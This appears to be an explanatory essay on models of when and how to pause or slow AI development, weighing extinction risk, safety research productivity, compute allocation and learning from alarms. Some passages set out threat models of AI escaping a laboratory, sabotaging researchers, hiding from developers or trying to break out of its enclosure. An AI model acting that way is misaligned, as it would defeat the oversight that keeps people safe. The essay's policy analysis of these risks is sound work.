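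For a launch risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years under Bostrom's model and about 38 years under Binder's formula with a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The longer wait would reduce the launch risk to about 1 per cent instead of 19. But at today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during the additional 28 years, and on Bostrom's assumptions a successful launch would have saved most of them.

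Bostrom's paper sets the long-term view aside for later work, but it cites his 2003 argument that even very long delays can be best for humanity if they reduce the risk of extinction. The paper's figure of 97 per cent is therefore not the risk that society should accept all things considered. The paper does show that the case for a very long delay depends on giving a lot of weight to people who do not exist yet, a weighting that some readers will find obvious and others will reject.

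Clancy encounters the same disagreement when asking whether faster science is good, given that it may help terrorists engineer viruses. Leaving aside threats to civilisation itself, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harm if the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of the population a year. The forecasts Clancy considers best are well below that. They come from a tournament in which experts and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) debated long-term risks.

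The answer becomes much less clear once Clancy includes extinction. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the experts are right, and the long-term future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, then in one version of the model society should not speed up science. Under the superforecasters' estimates, the future would have to be worth vastly more to justify the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but neither group has a record of predicting extinction.

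### How much danger is wealth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. In one model, AI speeds up economic growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to run it.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, and a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6 per cent (1 per cent of six times a year's consumption), so society should continue. As people get richer, they value extra money less and staying alive more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

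How long society should run AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, society should run AI for 40 years, which would raise incomes 55-fold but carry a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If each doubling brings only half the improvement of the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. In the second case, even unlimited wealth would not justify an extinction risk above one in seven.

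Longer lives change this, because someone who already has plenty of money may still want many more years. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones finds that society should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. This largely explains how Bostrom can arrive at 97 per cent while stopping after a few years can be optimal in Jones's model, since a delay is much easier to justify if people lose only income than if some die waiting.

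In this model, stopping avoids danger but does not make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper by allowing for the possibility that a pause improves safety. An error in the original code made it miss some of the best pauses, and the August 2025 correction added further cases in which society should pause.

Jones's earlier *Life and Growth* (2016) allows for the invention of safer technology. As Clancy explains, a society that gets richer in this model increasingly directs its inventors towards saving lives, even though this slows economic growth. Some evidence fits this prediction. Health has taken a rising share of research spending, and the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. These are only correlations, but they raise the possibility that growth leads societies to invest more in safety. If so, a general slowdown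 would delay some of the mitigation it was meant to allow time for.

### Does danger fall with progress or with time?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this into an argument against slowing technology in general. They start with *state hazard*, the danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. If the world faces a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and needs 50 years at the present pace to reach a safe level of technology, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5 per cent. If technology stops advancing, the dangerous period never ends and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

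Reaching a more dangerous level of the technology early still raises the risk over the following few years, so someone who cares only about the next decade might reasonably want to slow down.

The argument assumes that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and that all technologies speed up together. A temporary burst of speed helps only if technology is also on course to become safe quickly enough to keep the total risk below 100 per cent. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain with or without the burst. Even then, a permanent increase in speed may make survival possible by bringing safety sooner.

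Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growing wealth is a reason to expect a safer future. In their model, each new technology is dangerous, but society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. A poor society gives up very little, while a rich one gives up much more because it misses the money less and has a more valuable future to protect. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls, as some kinds of pollution do when countries get richer. Lasting safety requires the value of extra consumption to fall fast enough as society gets richer, roughly as in the four-and-a-half-year case above. Society must also be able to lower the hazard by spending only its additional income on safety.

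Faster progress brings a modest benefit in their main example. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Another danger, *step hazard*, comes from the advances themselves, as when researchers run an experiment that might go badly wrong. If each experiment is equally risky whenever it takes place, as Jones assumes, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, perhaps because safety inspectors can't keep up, faster progress increases step hazard.

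In the newest version of their paper, which combines the two kinds of hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes their finding that this rate is above zero if there is any state hazard, and takes it to mean that "risk is not eliminated by waiting".

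But the best rate, even if it is positive, may still be lower than the current one. Suppose the world has to take 40 steps to reach safety. State hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, and each step adds 0.025 per cent multiplied by the number of steps taken that year. The total risk is then about 5 per cent at one step a year, about 4 per cent at two, about 5 per cent at four, and more than 8 per cent at eight. A world taking eight steps a year should slow down but not stop. Nobody can say whether the real world is moving too fast or too slowly without knowing how quickly step hazard rises with speed.

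Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. Policies and tools make the world safer on a fixed timetable, while new technology makes it more dangerous. Humanity may survive indefinitely if technology advances slowly enough for safety to stay ahead, but a catastrophe becomes certain if technology advances too fast. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, mitigation in this example depends on the date rather than the level of technology.

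A treaty takes years to negotiate however rich the countries are, but vaccines and better tools for safety research arrive sooner if technology advances faster. Wealth helps only if someone spends it on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their model that governments weigh this spending correctly, but note that others consider the actual response to existential risk far from optimal. In work presented in 2025, Jones argued that even selfish considerations suggest that society spends too little on AI safety.

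Their result also concerns technology as a whole. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. Similarly, a government could delay one AI system while other research continued. The delay would then prolong other dangers only to the extent that the system would have reduced them.

Even a complete standstill for one year could be worthwhile if safety improved enough in that time. If today's hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the standstill would add about 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. If safety research continued during that year and cut the risk posed by a later AI launch from 5 to 4.5 per cent, it would remove 0.5 percentage points, about five times what the standstill added.

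## Delay while earlier AI systems are already in use

A developer that holds back its next AI model usually keeps the current one running for customers and its own researchers. If the current model is dangerous, each month of delay is another month in which it could cause a catastrophe. The single-launch models of delay leave out this risk because in them AI does no harm before the launch.

Gan includes it in the model behind the earlier figure of 2.9 months for halving the danger. The model covers one laboratory's *takeoff period*, when AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. The period starts when an AI model can do all of software engineering and ends when one outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI during this period.

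The inputs are judgments rather than estimates from data. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where the group offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain. The group assumes that, without restrictions, the takeoff would last 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to around 40 per cent. Many people would start from a much lower figure than 75 per cent. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

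### How danger and safety knowledge build up

At full speed, the laboratory puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research (making models more capable), 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. Its computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up the research, so the first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half takes only three.

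Here state hazard comes from having a model in use, and step hazard from training a more capable one. Step hazard depends on how far the laboratory advances, but not on how fast. Safety research lowers both in the same proportion. If S is the laboratory's stock of safety knowledge, the hazard rate is

η = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S),

where h is the monthly state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard of one unit of capability, and pace is the number of units gained per month. Both h and k are hazards before any protection. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Knowledge gained on an early model also protects people from every later one, which is the main reason for pausing to do safety research.

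*Safety productivity* is how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard. In Gan's scenario, a month of the usual safety work adds 0.086 to S, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3 per cent. Extra computing power speeds up this work, but with diminishing returns. The laboratory learns 2.2 times as fast if it moves all its capability research into safety, and 2.7 times as fast if it also stops serving customers. If it instead uses all its computing power to serve customers during a pause, it still learns at half the usual speed, because Gan assumes that a laboratory learns something from studying the models it has deployed.

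Nobody has measured safety productivity in these units. Gan obtains the 0.086 by assuming that 12 months of ordinary safety research at the start would achieve the whole drop from 75 to 40 per cent. This is generous, because the AI Futures Project also expected its regulation to lead companies to choose safer but more expensive designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw any they caught misbehaving. If these measures account for much of the drop, research is less productive than Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the same 12 months would lower the risk from 75 per cent to only 57.

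### What a month of pause is worth

Hazard rates add up over time to a *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The 75 per cent probability at full speed corresponds to H = 1.386.

Suppose the laboratory pauses capability research for a short time and then continues exactly as it would have done. Each month of the pause adds m to its safety knowledge. This lowers all the hazard still ahead, A, by a fraction of about m, and so saves m × A. But the current model also stays in use for an extra month, which adds its state hazard, w, after allowing for existing protection. The value of a month of pause is therefore

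v = mA − w.

At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The pause adds little risk because the first model is hardly dangerous, and it removes much more because almost all the danger is still to come. Twelve such months reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.875 rather than 12 × 0.117 = 1.40, because each month reduces a hazard that earlier months have already lowered. The remaining cumulative hazard is 0.511, or a risk of 40 per cent.

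The table applies Gan's formulas at four dates.

| Start of the pause | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved per month by research (mA) | Added per month by waiting (w) | Value of a month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a pause reaches zero at month 15.9 of 18. After that, a pause makes a catastrophe more likely, because the model in use is already very dangerous and new knowledge can remove less of the danger still ahead. People may be most inclined to demand a pause at this stage, when the danger is obvious.

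The exact date when pausing stops being worthwhile depends on how the laboratory uses the computing power it frees. If it moves its capability research into safety, a month of pause is worth 0.255 at the start, and pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all the freed computing power to customers, pausing stays worthwhile until month 14.8.

The result also depends on the current model staying in use. At month 17, waiting adds 0.183 a month to the risk and research removes 0.057. The pause would reduce the risk again if withdrawing the model from customers and restricting its use inside the laboratory cut the state hazard by about 70 per cent or more. A late pause therefore has to cover the use of the newest model as well as the training of the next one. This restriction could slow safety research, though, since the newest model may also be the most useful one for that work.

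### Meeting a limit on danger and a deadline

Gan also considers whether a laboratory could keep two promises made by a regulator. The first is to keep the hazard rate below 0.0492 a month (about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies). The second is not to delay any stage of development by more than 12 months, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

The final model's unprotected state hazard is 2.82 a month, the figure described earlier as 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit requires S = ln 57 = 4.05, or 5.84 halvings. At 2.94 months each, these take at least 17.2 months. Reordering the work does not help, because the laboratory must still produce the same knowledge before it finishes and cannot produce it any faster.

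The laboratory has 30 months, the 18 it would need at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety productivity is lower than Gan assumes, the minimum learning time of 17.2 months rises in inverse proportion. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed value, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no policy can satisfy both promises.

In practice 0.57 is not enough, because a laboratory that spends all its time on safety never builds the final model. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough, using a policy called *learn-then-replay*. The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, without making its models more capable. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original path of development, exactly a year late, with 12.5 per cent of its computing power instead of 50, and use the other 87.5 per cent for safety. Gan leaves open whether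 any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

Learn-then-replay leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69, and a 2 per cent risk if productivity is as high as Gan assumes. In exchange for the lower risk, customers get no services for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have received, because the laboratory has much more computing power and better models in the later years.

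Evidence about safety productivity would reduce the loss of services to customers. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least as high as Gan assumes, the laboratory could learn for only 7.5 months and then divide its computing power between capability research (21 per cent), safety (40 per cent) and customers (39 per cent). Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of their services over five years. However, this policy could leave a risk of 8 per cent instead of 2 because it has no safety margin.

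The 13 per cent figure is probably too low. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for it. Without that growth, the policy could not free computing power for safety during the replay, and the five-year cost would not be as low. Learn-then-replay also depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of what the laboratory learns from the first model no longer applies to the last, the policy works only if productivity is at least 1.07 times the assumed value, so it fails in Gan's own scenario.

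A laboratory can also reduce the risk without slowing capability research, by moving computing power from customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that if customers give up services worth about two months of the takeoff period, and the laboratory does most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower. For the same loss of services, the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point. On these assumptions, a modest safety programme benefits much more from extra computing power than from extra time.

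Whether it is less harmful to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on what happens when the takeoff ends. If the laboratory can then switch its research computers to serving customers, delaying the end harms customers a lot, and taking computing power from them now is less harmful. If it can't, perhaps because it built those computers for training, slowing capability research is less harmful. Gan puts the dividing line at customers receiving 63.5 per cent of the computing power after the takeoff.

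### When safety research achieves nothing

In the worst case for delay, safety research has no effect and slower development makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a laboratory builds three models and uses each for two months, with state hazards of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 a month. Its total state hazard is 0.222. A laboratory that works at half the speed has the same step hazard but uses each model for four months, so its total state hazard is 0.444.

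A pause can have the opposite effect if computing power keeps growing. Suppose the laboratory keeps its first model in use for an extra six months, which adds 0.006 to the total. If the additional computing power then lets it move through the other two models 10 per cent faster, that subtracts 0.022. The total falls by 0.016, although the laboratory has learned nothing.

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the laboratory waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 per cent. The final model arrives only five months late. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the laboratory then waits with a more dangerous model.

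All of this benefit comes from rushing through the most dangerous stage after the pause. Many people see such a rush as a reason not to pause. They worry that the computing power that builds up during the pause, called a *compute overhang*, will allow a sudden burst of progress when the pause ends. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that better algorithms can build up too. The world would also have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, and nobody can control who runs one.

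Gan's result assumes that taking a step faster does not make it more dangerous. After the 12-month pause, the laboratory completes development in 11.2 months instead of 18, which is 60 per cent faster on average. If that speed made each step about 25 per cent more dangerous, the benefit would disappear. Rushed testing could plausibly have an effect this large. A regulator could prevent the rush by limiting the computing power for capability research after the pause. Learn-then-replay does this, because the laboratory repeats its original path at the original speed.

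### Six rules for slowing a laboratory

Gan compares six rules that a regulator could impose. The safety floor causes no delay, and each of the other five delays development by at most a year at the assumed productivity. The range in the table covers ten versions of the scenario, which differ in how productive safety research is, how long its results stay useful and whether the danger continues after the takeoff.

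| Rule | What the laboratory must do | Fall in risk in the scenario (points) | Range across ten versions (points) | If safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Limit capability research to 7.7% of computing power and give safety 25% | 58.6 | 15.3 to 70.9 | Risk rises by 5.4 |
| Pause with safety research | Move all capability research into safety for a year | 54.8 | 20.8 to 67.8 | Risk falls by 4.9 |
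| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety | 29.1 | 7.4 to 43.7 | No change |
| Pause to serve customers | Give all computing power to customers for a year | 12.3 | 6.4 to 16.7 | Risk falls by 3.6 |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down when the hazard rate reaches the limit | 10.5 | −24.5 to 73.7 | The laboratory can never finish |
| Older research models | Use only models from 21 months earlier to do AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 to 36.0 | Risk rises by 16.8 |

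Negative numbers mean the rule makes a catastrophe more likely. The rule on older models raises this risk most when safety research achieves nothing, because it slows the laboratory mainly towards the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

The risk ceiling has little effect in the main scenario. In Gan's simulation, the laboratory works at full speed until it reaches the ceiling in month 13, then stays close to it for another 17 months. Seventeen months at a hazard of 0.049 per month add about 0.83 to the cumulative hazard, so the total risk is still 64.5 per cent. A laboratory might well comply more sensibly by starting its safety work earlier. But a monthly limit does little to limit the total risk, since a laboratory that spent all 30 months at the ceiling would run a 77 per cent risk.

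The AI Futures Project, whose numbers Gan uses, ranks these options in almost the opposite order. It considers a well-run system of risk limits ideal, and criticises fixed shares of computing power because most of the delay they produce comes while AI is still relatively weak. It wants to slow down late, when the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

The disagreement is mostly about safety productivity, which stays constant in Gan's main scenario. In one alternative version it triples as models become more capable, and in another it rises with the laboratory's computing power. In those two versions, the risk ceiling does better than all the other rules and lowers the risk by 65 and 74 points, respectively.

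### Whether to pause early or late

Gan tests timing directly by letting the laboratory choose when to take a single 12-month pause. During the pause, the laboratory moves its capability research into safety, and afterwards it continues along its original path. The risk without a pause is 75 per cent in every row of the table.

| Safety productivity | Early knowledge that is still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk after pausing at once | Risk after pausing in the best month |
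|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripling research productivity does not by itself justify waiting to pause. A year of safety research at the start removes about 89 per cent of all later hazard, so better research could remove at most the other 11 per cent. But waiting until month 12 exposes the laboratory to about 11 per cent of the total hazard, which later research cannot undo. Even perfect research at month 12 would therefore only match an immediate pause.

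If early knowledge also fades, a pause at the start protects people much less from the final models, and it is better to wait until month 9. But choosing the wrong date makes a difference of only 3 percentage points. When Gan stretches the takeoff period to 36 months, the best time to start the pause in the last row moves to month 26, and the difference grows to 6 points.

A laboratory that can pause for only a few weeks has more reason to save the pause for later than one that can pause for a year. A short pause removes only a small part of the hazard ahead, which leaves plenty for more productive research to remove. All else equal, a pause of a few weeks would be worth as much at month 12 as at the start if safety research had become about 27 per cent more productive by then.

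A risk ceiling can also force the laboratory to wait. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge fades, a ceiling of 0.15 a month leaves only starting dates between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the laboratory starts earlier, a year of research produces too little lasting knowledge to protect people from the final models, and if it starts later, it has already exceeded the ceiling.

Gan does not account for a political risk of pausing early. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful.

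#### Safety work on the finished system

The case for a late pause is much stronger in Bostrom's model with phases, because safety work speeds up sharply once researchers can study the finished system. The risk at launch is p0 × e^(−R), where p0 is the risk of launching today and R is the total safety progress across the phases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the initial risk p0 is 20 per cent and the system will exist in five years. Until then, safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 16 weeks, by 25 per cent over the following year, and by 5 per cent a year after that. The risk drops from 20 to 15.5 per cent in the first five years, and then to 8.1 per cent during a 1.3-year pause. If the developer hurries and builds the system in two years, the same pause brings the risk to 9.4 per cent. The risk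 is slightly higher, but people get the benefits three years sooner. For many combinations of initial risk and speed of progress, Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years.

The higher productivity of late research explains only part of the difference between Bostrom and Gan. In Bostrom's model, AI cannot cause the catastrophe before the launch, so a developer that hurries through the early phase runs no extra risk from AI on the way and can then keep the finished system waiting in safety. In Gan's formula, Bostrom's assumptions make w zero and keep the whole danger in A until the launch, so the best time to pause is when research is most productive. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that hurries to the end has been through most of the danger by the time it stops, and it then waits with its most dangerous model in use.

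So the value of the advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth" depends heavily on whether a developer can keep a finished system safely. The system might escape, or sabotage the work of researchers who use it. The more they use it to speed up that work, the harder it is to say that the system is not yet in use.

A small risk during the pause can considerably reduce how long a developer should wait. In the example, suppose the finished system has a 0.5 per cent chance each month of causing a catastrophe inside the laboratory. Waiting is worthwhile for the first 16 weeks, when the launch risk falls by more than one percentage point a month, but not in the following year, when it falls by about a quarter of a point a month. The developer should then launch after 16 weeks instead of 1.3 years, or find a way to keep the system more securely.

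Bostrom allows for the world becoming more dangerous during the pause, for instance because nearly finished AI systems help people make biological weapons or raise the chance of war. Doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pauses only modestly, though a larger increase would shorten them more.

#### When the need for safety work peaks

The case for a late pause also depends on how much danger remains after it. The *safety tax* is the extra effort developers must put into keeping a system acceptably safe, on top of the effort of making it capable. It may be highest when systems are mildly or moderately superhuman.

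A system about as clever as a person has few ways to threaten humanity as a whole. It would struggle to build up independent power or to set up a leading AI laboratory in secret. If it tried to hide inside an existing laboratory, it would have to outwit developers who were looking for it and controlled the machines. By the time systems are vastly superhuman, people and earlier AI systems may have worked out much of the theory of making them safe. Between these two stages, systems are dangerous and the theory is still immature.

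This argument is informal, and a new kind of AI could make the earlier methods useless. But if the argument is right, the danger peaks around or after the point where Gan stops counting risk. At month 17 of Gan's scenario, a pause that moves capability research into safety is no longer worthwhile. It would be worthwhile if the period after month 18 carried about a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe and the same knowledge helped to reduce that risk. In one of Gan's ten versions, state hazard continues after the takeoff, and late slowdowns do much better. The rule on older research models then lowers the risk by 30 points instead of 7, and the risk ceiling lowers it by 52 instead of 11.

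AI may also automate capability research before it automates safety research. Success is easier to measure in capability research, so it is easier to train an AI to do it, while good safety work may need harder judgments about which directions are safe. Between those two points, models would be dangerous without being much help with safety, so a pause then would have greater downsides and achieve less than one a little later. Developers could shorten this period by building AI tools for safety research first, which would not require them to delay anything else.

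## How learning changes when the risks are also being reduced

The laboratory in Gan's scenario knows how dangerous its models are and only has to decide when to make them safer. Real developers are usually also trying to find out whether their models are dangerous. Testing and repair affect each other, because a repair changes the risk that testers are measuring, and a test result changes how much repair seems necessary.

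### Learning from the absence of disaster

Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful and that, if it is, a disaster will make this obvious after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster is then mild evidence that the technology is beneficial. If p is the probability that the technology is harmful and κ is the annual rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, p changes at the rate −κp(1 − p) until one occurs. With κ = 0.05, p falls from 20 per cent to 8.4 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3 per cent after 40.

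Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) use this learning rule in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and they suffer damage for ever. A sector should adopt once its extra output per year exceeds

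p × κ × (chance of getting stuck) × (loss if stuck).

As years without a disaster lower p, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is therefore gradual, typically slow at first and faster once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, that society discounts the future at 4 per cent, and that half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60.

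A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a disaster does damage in proportion to the technology's power, so the damage grows faster too. Faster improvement also means that a short delay gives up less relative to the benefits still to come. Under the formula, the faster-improving technology gets its first users earlier than the slower-improving one, after about 9 years instead of 18. But it then spreads so slowly that after 40 years it is in 30 per cent of sectors, compared with 78 per cent for the other.

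The result depends heavily on the damage being permanent. At a 4 per cent discount rate, the total damage in a stuck sector is worth 71 times the current yearly damage if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 times if it improves by 3.8 per cent. If people repair the technology after a disaster at a rate of 0.05 a year, these multiples drop to about 16 and 19. Full adoption then takes about 24 years for the slower-improving technology and 15 for the faster-improving one, so in this example even slow repair reverses the paradox that the better technology spreads more slowly.

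Damage must also be large and keep pace with the technology's power. In an online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that if damage stays constant instead, a technology that improves faster should be adopted faster. They argue that many feared harms of generative AI grow with its capabilities, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation.

### Learning from use

In this model, people learn equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024) questions this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans compares "lab learning", which needs no adoption, with learning by doing, which reveals a harm only if people use the technology. In Gans's model, a regulator chooses how widely people may adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of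 full adoption, so 50 per cent adoption gives the regulator a 50 per cent chance of seeing the harm.

The table applies this to the numbers from the earlier two-date example. A year of full use produces a benefit of 10 if the system is beneficial and damage of 15 if it is harmful. The discount factor is 0.9, and the laboratory tests detect 80 per cent of harmful systems. A regulator who considered only a single year would allow adoption if the chance of harm was below 40 per cent.

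| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Best first-year adoption if the chance of harm is 30% | Best first-year adoption if the chance of harm is 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not learn | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 81% | 46% |
| From laboratory tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests | No | 0% | 0% |

(These figures come from working through the model's payoffs, because some of the formulas in Gans's manuscript contain sign errors.)

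If people learn from use and can reverse adoption, the regulator should allow full adoption even at a 42 per cent chance of harm. The first year has an expected loss of 0.5, but the regulator learns from it whether to continue. Full adoption remains worthwhile up to a 56 per cent chance of harm. If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder, and both choose partial adoption. Laboratory tests never give a reason to adopt sooner, since the results will arrive whether or not the technology is in use.

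The advice to wait depends on whether laboratory tests can reveal the harm. Gans thinks they often can for drugs and physical products, which behave much the same after release as in the laboratory. Harm that depends on how people respond is harder to detect. A school that tries an AI tutor for a term might see pupils lose motivation because the tutor can do their homework, but miss the gains from personal tuition that take years to appear. The short trial would then make a useful product look harmful. A new social media algorithm could instead look harmless at first and change people's behaviour only after wide release.

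Gans also considers mitigation, meaning preparations that would reduce the damage if AI proved harmful. In the example with a 42 per cent chance of harm and reversible adoption, if better cyber security cut the damage from 15 a year to 10, the first year of use would have an expected gain of 1.6 instead of a loss of 0.5. But the value of what people learn from that year would fall from 5.2 to 3.8, because they would have less damage to avoid. Gans concludes that a regulator who plans to invest more in mitigation has less need to learn, whether by speeding up adoption or by waiting.

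### Learning and repair together

In Gans's model, mitigation makes a harmful technology less damaging but doesn't change the probability that it is harmful. In the model with a mitigation rate, repairs change that probability while people are trying to estimate it. When Koh and Sanguanmoo add mitigation to their model, they also note in passing that people still learn about the risks by waiting, but the risks now change over time.

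Take the company from the earlier examples, which starts with a 30 per cent chance that its system is harmful and repairs harmful systems at a rate of λ = 0.20 a year before deployment. Suppose that a harmful system also sets off alarms at a rate of κ = 0.20 a year, and that a beneficial one never does. An alarm here is a warning that does no damage itself, such as a test in which the system tries to break out of its enclosure. As long as no alarm sounds, p changes at the rate

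−λp − κp(1 − p).

The term λp is the effect of repairs, and κp(1 − p) is the reassurance from hearing no alarm. An alarm means the system is certainly harmful at that moment, so p jumps to 1.

Learning spreads out the company's possible beliefs but doesn't change their average, which only mitigation lowers. The chance of an alarm is κp per unit of time, and an alarm raises p by 1 − p, so on average alarms raise p by exactly as much as silence lowers it. After 3.6 years, for example, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least one alarm has sounded, and in those cases p averages about 65 per cent. In the other 89 per cent of cases, p has fallen to 8 per cent. The average over all cases is 14.6 per cent, the same as it would be with repairs alone.

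The table shows the probability that the system is harmful after a number of years of silence. In the last column, the years start from an alarm.

| Years of silence | Repairs only | Alarms only | Repairs and alarms | Repairs and alarms, after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 26% | 21% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 15% | 62% |
| 4 | 13% | 16% | 7% | 34% |
| 8 | 6% | 8% | 1% | 8% |
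| Years needed to reach 8% | 6.6 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 7.9 |

To deploy at 8 per cent, the company must wait 3.6 years if no alarm sounds, compared with 6.6 years with repairs alone. After an alarm, it must wait about 8 more years if no other alarm follows, which is only slightly more likely than not. Allowing for all possible alarms, the average wait from the start is about 4.5 years.

If the company could only learn about the risk, an alarm would therefore lead it to abandon the system for good. When repairs are also under way, the company waits longer instead. Just after the alarm, the absence of further alarms is hardly reassuring, because the company knows that the system was harmful very recently. After a few years, it is good evidence that the repairs have worked.

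How long the company would have to wait after an alarm depends on the mitigation rate. If the rate were 0.02 instead of 0.20, the wait would be 22 years, which most companies would probably regard as abandoning the technology.

The 8 per cent target is the deployment threshold from the earlier case in which deployment cut the mitigation rate to 0.05. Keeping this target fixed makes the waits easy to compare, but the chance to learn lowers the true threshold. If deployment is irreversible, the company has an extra reason to keep waiting at 8 per cent, because an alarm might sound next month, while it can still respond. With the earlier benefits, damages and discount rate, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. The company then waits almost five years if no alarm sounds, which is still less than 6.6 years. Its best plan is worth 13.2 units, compared with 11.5 when it could only make repairs.

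### Evidence about a changing risk

Repairs make old test results out of date. Suppose an alarm sounded three years ago and the company then switched its alarm system off. At a mitigation rate of 0.20, the chance that the system is still harmful is 55 per cent, so a critic who cites the alarm as proof of danger today is wrong almost half the time. Averages of past data can also overstate the current risk. If an accident rate has fallen steadily at 20 per cent a year, the average over the past ten years is about three times the current rate.

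In this model, a good result stays valid because a beneficial system cannot become harmful. Real systems can become harmful because engineers keep changing them and may introduce a new fault while removing an old one. Careful measurement also requires leaving a system unchanged for a while, which conflicts with repairing it.

A quiet period is also hard to interpret. In the example, after 3.6 years without an alarm, there is a 79 per cent chance that the system was beneficial all along, a 13 per cent chance that it was harmful but the engineers repaired it before it caused an alarm, and an 8 per cent chance that it is still harmful and the company has been lucky. These cases look the same from the outside, and the company may well credit its safety team even though there was most probably nothing to repair.

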